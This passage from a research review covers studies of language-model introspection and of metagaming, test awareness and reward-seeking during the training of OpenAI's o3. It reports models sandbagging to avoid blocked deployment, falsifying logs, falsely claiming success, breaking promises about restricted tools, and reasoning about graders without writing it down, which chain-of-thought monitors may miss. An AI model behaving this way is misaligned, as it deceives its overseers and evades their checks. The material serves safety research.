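Staying close to the starting model doesn't explain the result, since removing the reference model made little difference and adding a KL penalty to SFT did not help. Good answers alone were not enough either. The model had to learn to prefer the better answer over the worse one, since the effect vanished when the answers were labeled better or worse at random.

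The negative scores mean that a model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. This may be because strong injections garble some replies, and the grader counted garbled replies as failures to detect. SFT seems to have barely changed the model's ability to tell the two cases apart, since its scores were close to the starting −11.5.

The pairs didn't need to be about introspection. Training on pairs from just one subject, such as code, mathematics or multilingual text, gave a positive score whichever subject was used, and leaving out any one subject still gave a score of at least +8.3.

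The ability appeared even though the dataset was complete before training began and other models had written much of it, so neither fresh sampling nor the model's own text was needed. On-policy methods often combine those two ingredients with a third, training against worse answers, which was the one that mattered here. In the chemistry experiment on forgetting, the source of the answers mattered instead.

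Macar and colleagues did not compare these runs with DPO on new answers from the model, so fresh samples might still help. Their results also depended on β, and DPO scored −0.3 when it was 0.5 instead of 0.1. When they applied DPO to the base version of Gemma, the best score was +4.6, while Google's finished model scored +38.2. Something else in Gemma's post-training must account for most of the difference, and they could not reproduce it.

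### How an injection turns a no into a yes

Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism in the finished Gemma model by injecting concepts at layer 37 of 62. They used a tool that splits a layer's activity into features, which are components that tend to respond to particular kinds of input.

In the layers just after the injection, a great many features become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to exclamations or changes of topic. The researchers call these features evidence carriers, because each provides a little evidence that something is unusual.

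Later layers contain gate features, which push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them. Resetting the strongest gates to their usual level during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still often name the concept if forced to begin by saying that it had detected one, so detecting and naming a concept depend largely on different parts of the network.

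In the base model, the most important gate responded much more weakly to injections than it did after post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have built part of the mechanism, rather than just making the model more likely to report what it could already detect.

Post-training also hides some of the ability. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this denial was related to how the models learn to refuse requests. When the researchers removed the activity pattern associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

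Training a single vector to add to Gemma's activations on every trial produced an even larger gain, without any false positives. The researchers trained the vector on 400 concepts to make Gemma give a prepared answer saying whether there was an injection and what it was about. Detection rose by about 75 points on 100 other concepts. Training on fixed answers can therefore improve detection considerably when the answers describe the model's actual state, even though SFT on ordinary good answers did not.

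### An injected thought or just something odd?

Correctly reporting whether an injection occurred may require less self-knowledge than it seems. In an experiment with only normal and injected trials, a model can score well by detecting that something is unusual, without identifying the cause as an outside change to its activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it, without directly altering its activations. When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B gave results much like Claude's on the ordinary trials. But both models also often reported an injection when the prompt had caused the obsession.

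The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. The instruction to be obsessed was visible in the prompt, which was an easy clue for any model that understood the difference.

This fits the circuit in Gemma, which combines many weak signs that something is unusual. It doesn't show that the models lack introspection, and Singh and colleagues think the models could probably learn to separate the two cases. But a simple alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold would also pass the original test, and few people would call that introspection.

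Claude may do better than these open models. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept over a sentence as models read it. The models could often name the concept and still copy out the sentence correctly, so they were not simply mistaking the injection for text. But Lindsey did not include Singh's third kind of trial, and Singh and colleagues could not run it on Claude because they had no access to its activations.

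### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might be able to predict its own behavior without being able to detect changes in its activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of prediction by asking models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of the reply it would give if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would normally reply "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out its reply first.

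Models were poor at predicting their own replies without training on the task. Binder and colleagues collected a model's replies, turned them into 30,000 questions paired with correct predictions, and used these for supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 26.4% to 48.5%.

A model could learn to predict its own behaviour from general patterns in its recorded behaviour, which another model could learn too. The researchers therefore trained GPT-4o to predict Llama, using the same number of examples. Although GPT-4o is the stronger model, it predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap in a separate test, where GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

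This advantage is evidence of privileged access, the ability to use information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model partly works out its reply internally, then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain why the method failed for long replies, such as when a model had to name the main character of a story it would write. A model can't work out a whole story internally before producing the first word of its prediction.

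Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was correct 76.5% of the time.

Later papers differ on how general the advantage is. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) argues that earlier tests often fail to distinguish introspection from general knowledge, but it also reports some privileged access. The tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's own reply and working out which of five similar questions had led to a given answer. Without special training, models were better on average at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (p = 0.021). Models might succeed at some of these tasks through familiarity with their own style rather than access to their internal states.

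Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that models do not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models do. They asked models how often a change to the prompt would alter their answer. After training on this kind of question, Qwen3-8B predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour better than Llama itself did. But between Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. A possible explanation is that general ability matters more for predicting whether a change to the prompt will mislead a model, while access to one's own habits matters more for predicting short, arbitrary replies.

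### Fixed records of a model's own behaviour

Binder's training data came from the model, but the method was not on-policy in the usual sense, because the researchers recorded the model's behaviour once and then trained it on the finished dataset. In these examples, the model trained on the second letter of its reply, "o", rather than on the reply itself, "Togo". The data are specific to the model because the labels are true of it and might be false of another. If GPT-4o would have answered "Samoa", its label would have been "a".

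Training could use fresh samples of the behaviour that the labels describe, of the model's predictions about that behaviour, or of both. Binder's method used fixed data for both. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so the model kept generating new predictions, but they normally scored these against labels recorded from the starting model. Updating the labels as the model changed made no significant difference.

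One reason may be that their training changed the model's other behaviour only slightly. But Binder's results suggest that old labels can be enough even when behaviour changes more. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further training in self-prediction. On new prompts where its replies had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. It seems to have learned to base its predictions on its current tendencies rather than on a set of facts about its old ones.

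Having the model write new predictions may matter more than updating the labels. In Zeng's experiments, reinforcement learning on one kind of question often improved performance on others, though unevenly. Improvements from SFT on the same data did not carry over reliably, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because the SFT model imitated prepared answers while the reinforcement learning model was scored on each attempt.

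The gains were small. Zeng and colleagues measured skill as the improvement over a simple guess based on the model's overall behaviour, so matching that guess scores zero. Training on all the tasks together raised Llama's score from −0.01 to 0.09, gpt-oss's from 0.08 to 0.13 and Qwen's from 0.11 to 0.12. Some of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer in the required format. More accurate predictions accounted for 45% of the improvement in Llama's raw score, 38% of gpt-oss's and 88% of Qwen's.

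Larger models make basic mistakes on these tests too. When the researchers added a misleading statement to one simple mathematics problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

### Accurate reports that bypass the internal state

Training can also teach a model to give accurate reports that don't depend on the internal states they describe, which researchers call causal bypass. For example, if one of the model's internal signals is usually high when it reads about sport, the model could learn to report a high value whenever the text mentions football, without using the signal.

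In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activity of a single neuron at a particular token, and tested whether the reports depended on the neuron itself. After SFT on naturally occurring values, the reports closely matched the neuron's activity on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value while the model was running. A model that was reading the neuron should have reported the new value. The reports followed the change to some extent for neurons in early layers and tokens near the end of the text, but were close to chance for late layers and earlier tokens.

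The stock-trading example showed the same distinction between observing and intervening. In ordinary records, the text and the neuron's activity vary together, so a model can learn to predict one from the other. Recording more of the model's own activity would not separate them. Tang and colleagues instead changed the neuron's value at random during training and taught the model to report the changed value. The trained model's reports followed the neuron much more closely and were more accurate on kinds of text that the model had not trained on.

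The skill carried over to new positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers outside the training data. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which signals to train on, which limits the method's use for finding unknown states. The models were also small, and reading off one neuron is much simpler than explaining a decision.

Injected concepts are less open to causal bypass, since a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. But a model that detects injections may still be unable to report states that arise naturally. To test whether the two abilities share mechanisms, Tang and colleagues disabled attention heads in their trained models. Disabling the heads most important for reporting natural values also substantially impaired reports of changed values, while disabling those most important for reporting changed values had less effect on reports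 of natural ones. Detecting a disturbance may therefore use only part of what a model needs to report its ordinary states.

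## Reasoning about graders and oversight during the training of OpenAI's o3

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. It includes recognising its own text and knowing whether developers are training it, testing it or using it for real work.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how reasoning about such circumstances changed while OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They followed part of the reinforcement learning (RL) that made o3 more capable, before any safety training.

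### Metagaming and awareness of tests

In tabletop games, players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game's story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. For example, a model fixing a program is metagaming if it considers hidden tests that nobody has mentioned. Thinking about the tests doesn't count as metagaming if the task describes all of them.

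A model can metagame without believing it is being tested. For example, a model in real use is metagaming if it follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation. A metagaming model can also be wrong about what the feedback rewards. It might correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that obeying them is rewarded.

The late version of o3 often used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. On OpenAI's blog, the researchers report that they tried pushing the model's internal activity along patterns that separate evaluation from deployment. The effects were mixed, and on some tests, pushing in either direction removed misaligned actions. The researchers concluded that evaluation versus deployment was probably the wrong distinction for describing the model's reasoning.

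### What changed during capability training

The alignment tests put o3 in situations where it might do something its developers don't want, such as falsifying a report. The capability tests were hard engineering problems. A monitoring model read o3's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering, and flagged metagaming.

The share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests, although this training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on the capability tests, so o3 had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

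Longer reasoning, which would give a model more chances to mention graders, doesn't explain the increase. In one test, Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

A better ability to recognize tests doesn't seem to explain the increase in this reasoning either. The researchers showed o3 records of tests and of real use and asked which was which, and its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. The training seems to have made o3 more inclined to reason about its circumstances without making it much better at identifying them.

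The increase also depended on the incentives in the task. In a test called Sandbagging QA, o3 learned that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Its awareness of the evaluation increased over training by several measures. Awareness did not increase in a second version, where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. A model in the second version has no reason to score low on purpose, so it may have less need to reason about what the evaluators want.

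More reasoning about oversight did not consistently make o3 behave better or worse. In one test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near where it started, while in many others it rose or stayed high. The researchers found no sign that o3 had taken on a villainous character, which some models do after training on narrow kinds of bad behaviour.

### A dispute over the definition and the transcripts

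The blogger nostalgebraist, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), objects that the definition depends on what a task's author intended. Two authors may write nearly the same prompt, one wanting the model to think only about the task and the other expecting it to consider how someone will assess its work. The model has only the text, and if it tries to work out which author wrote it, it is already reasoning outside the story.

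In one disputed transcript, from a set of questions about situational awareness, o3 is given a text and asked whether it is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model speculates at length about who wrote the question and why. nostalgebraist argues that the question is ambiguous and practically invites such speculation, so it is unclear what o3 should have done instead.

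One of the post's authors replied in the comments, accepting that the field needs better definitions but arguing that the concept is clear enough in other examples, such as a model that decides not to break a rule because a monitor might be watching. The disputed transcript was meant to show how hard it can be to classify a model's reasoning as aligned or misaligned, and the author agreed that the post should have explained this. nostalgebraist apologised for the tone of the criticism and said that the findings were valuable even though the concept was unsatisfactory.

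The criticism casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the increase. Without a clear definition, it is hard to say whether 20% or 40% of attempts contain metagaming, but the trend could still be real if the monitor applied the same standard to every version of o3. However, o3's vocabulary changed during training, which complicates the comparison. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and referred more often to oversight outside the story. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, so a monitor may have missed some cases.

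Both sides agree that the transcripts are hard to interpret. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters*, one of the authors says that reducing a chain of thought to a single motive is like reading tea leaves, because the same reasoning can fit many incompatible explanations.

### From capability training to release

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last version from the capability training they studied with the released model on three tests. In the Impossible Coding Task, the model has to fix a software problem that can't be fixed, and the test measures whether it falsely claims success. In Log Falsification, it has a strongly worded goal that it can achieve only by falsifying records. The figures are percentages of attempts:

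| Test | Metagaming: before safety training | Metagaming: released o3 | Misaligned actions: before | Misaligned actions: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1 | 58.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Log Falsification | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |

Misaligned actions on Log Falsification may have dropped because the model learned to be honest for the reasons its developers intended, or because it still reasons about oversight without writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had not yet found a way to tell these explanations apart.

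The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it expects a check may behave differently when it doesn't. Safety training can leave this habit in place, because a model that guesses wrongly about what a grader rewards and gets a low score can revise its guess and keep reasoning about graders. Penalising such thoughts in the written reasoning could teach the model to stop writing them down.

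Metagaming was rare in real use. A monitor and human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled turns by ChatGPT. The samples came from different models, so the two rates aren't comparable.

nostalgebraist suggests that training may have taught models to pursue a score mainly in situations that look graded, much as people use exam techniques in exams and not at work. In nostalgebraist's own daily use, recent models with a strong tendency to cheat on benchmarks did not cheat. The author who replied disagreed, pointing to other users who regularly see models cheat in ordinary programming work. nostalgebraist presents the idea as a hypothesis that researchers could test by giving a model the same task with and without the appearance of grading.

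### Why reward might favour reasoning about graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming helps earn reward in many kinds of tasks, so large amounts of RL may select for it in any sufficiently capable model. If attempts in which the model thinks about the grader succeed more often, training makes such thinking more common, even though nobody rewards it directly.

Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at programming problems include a thought about what the grader will check, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt by its success rate, as in the three-card game, the odds of such a thought grow by a fifth per round. After 14 rounds, it appears in about 40% of attempts.

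GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so reasoning that tends to accompany good solutions can become more common along with them, even if it doesn't cause them.

Reward could make metagaming more common without the model cheating. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3 rarely succeeded in exploiting flaws in its graders during the training they studied. If reward did make metagaming more common, it probably did so mostly through attempts that solved the problem properly. A programmer who considers which unusual inputs the tests might include may write better code.

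In the LessWrong discussion, one of the authors informally predicts when metagaming will occur by imagining a model that has seen only capability tasks with rewards for results, and asking when thinking about the grader would help it. The late version of o3 metagamed very little on one test in which users explicitly allowed an action that would otherwise be concerning. Following instructions was enough on that test. The exception was one of about 100 variants, which asked for material that someone could directly misuse.

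### What a comparison with fixed data would need

Metagaming increased during o3's on-policy training, but the measurements do not show that on-policy sampling caused the increase. The late version had trained longer on its own attempts, but it had also received more rewards for results and more updates of every kind. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not train a matching copy on fixed data for comparison.

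Such an experiment could start with three copies of the early version. One would continue with RL. A second would train by SFT on another model's successful solutions to the same problems, and a third on successful solutions that the early version had written beforehand. All three would receive the same number of updates. The researchers would also have to measure how often the solutions used for SFT mention graders, since SFT could teach a model to mention them by imitation.

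Alignment training, like capability training, can raise test awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this research, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that some of his team's alignment training at least doubled it.

Models can also learn about their situation from documents. In *Taken out of Context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that answers in German. The models could then act like these chatbots without seeing examples of their answers. Similarly, a model could learn from ordinary text that developers test language models and score their answers, then apply this to itself.

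### Same documents, different behaviour

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a later study of o3, used documents to separate what a model believes about its grader from how much it acts on that belief. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from metagaming because a model can reason about a grader and then ignore it.

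The researchers made two copies of an early version of o3 and two of a late version, both from before safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and reports in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other copy of each on documents with these preferences reversed. This contrast matters because a model trained only on the grader's preferences might generalise them to everyone else. The documents described preferences but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of behaviour to imitate.

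In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish its task without it. The figures are the percentages of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader wanted. The absolute rates are less informative, because both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting level, probably by making honesty a more prominent topic.

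The documents' growing effect was mostly specific to the grader, so the late version had not simply learned more from any document. Højmark and colleagues checked this with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding tests. Over the course of RL, o3 increasingly followed the preference that the documents attributed to the grader over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, their influence changed much less.

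Both versions learned about the grader from fixed text, but the one with more RL acted on that information more. This difference is better evidence for an effect of RL than the metagaming rates are, because it doesn't rely on what the model writes in its chain of thought. It doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, though, because no version received a matching amount of additional SFT.

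SFT can also teach a model to follow a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same project, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to make three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b eager to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python problems, each copy most strongly followed the preferences of those it had been trained to please. The researchers instilled these preferences deliberately, whereas the change in o3 was apparently a side effect of training it to solve problems. A fairer comparison would use SFT on ordinary solutions that don't mention pleasing a grader.

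### Evidence from newer models

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that written metagaming also increased during more recent RL runs, but give no figures. They also saw more reasoning about rewards when safety-trained models received further capability training, though they did not investigate this in depth.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar habit. Early in training, the model sometimes speculated about what a grader would check, even when the task didn't mention grading. In one case, when asked to add a post to a business's social media schedule, it listed what a grader would probably look for. Anthropic saw no clear cases of this in the finished model.

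To look for thoughts about graders that the model didn't write down, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of attempts from throughout its RL training. A tool translated the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each attempt into short descriptions, and a classifier flagged any that referred to grading. In about 5% of attempts, it flagged a description even though neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned a grader. The figure is an average over training, so it doesn't show whether these thoughts became more common or persisted in the finished model. Anthropic also warns that the method is too new to give precise rates.

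This makes the drop in o3's written metagaming weaker evidence that the model metagamed less. Højmark and colleagues found a related gap between what o3 wrote and what it did. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of attempts, but took final actions meant to satisfy a grader in 39–42%.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Fable 5. During training, the model's internal activity increasingly distinguished tasks with easily exploited graders from other tasks, and its unwritten reasoning about graders increased. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

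That last result supports the proposed mechanism, because RL should strengthen a representation that helps a model earn reward. But suppressing internal activity can also make a model worse in general. When Anthropic suppressed representations of test awareness in Opus 4.8, its output got worse, as it did when the researchers suppressed unrelated patterns for comparison. Some of Fable 5's lost reward may have come from this general effect.
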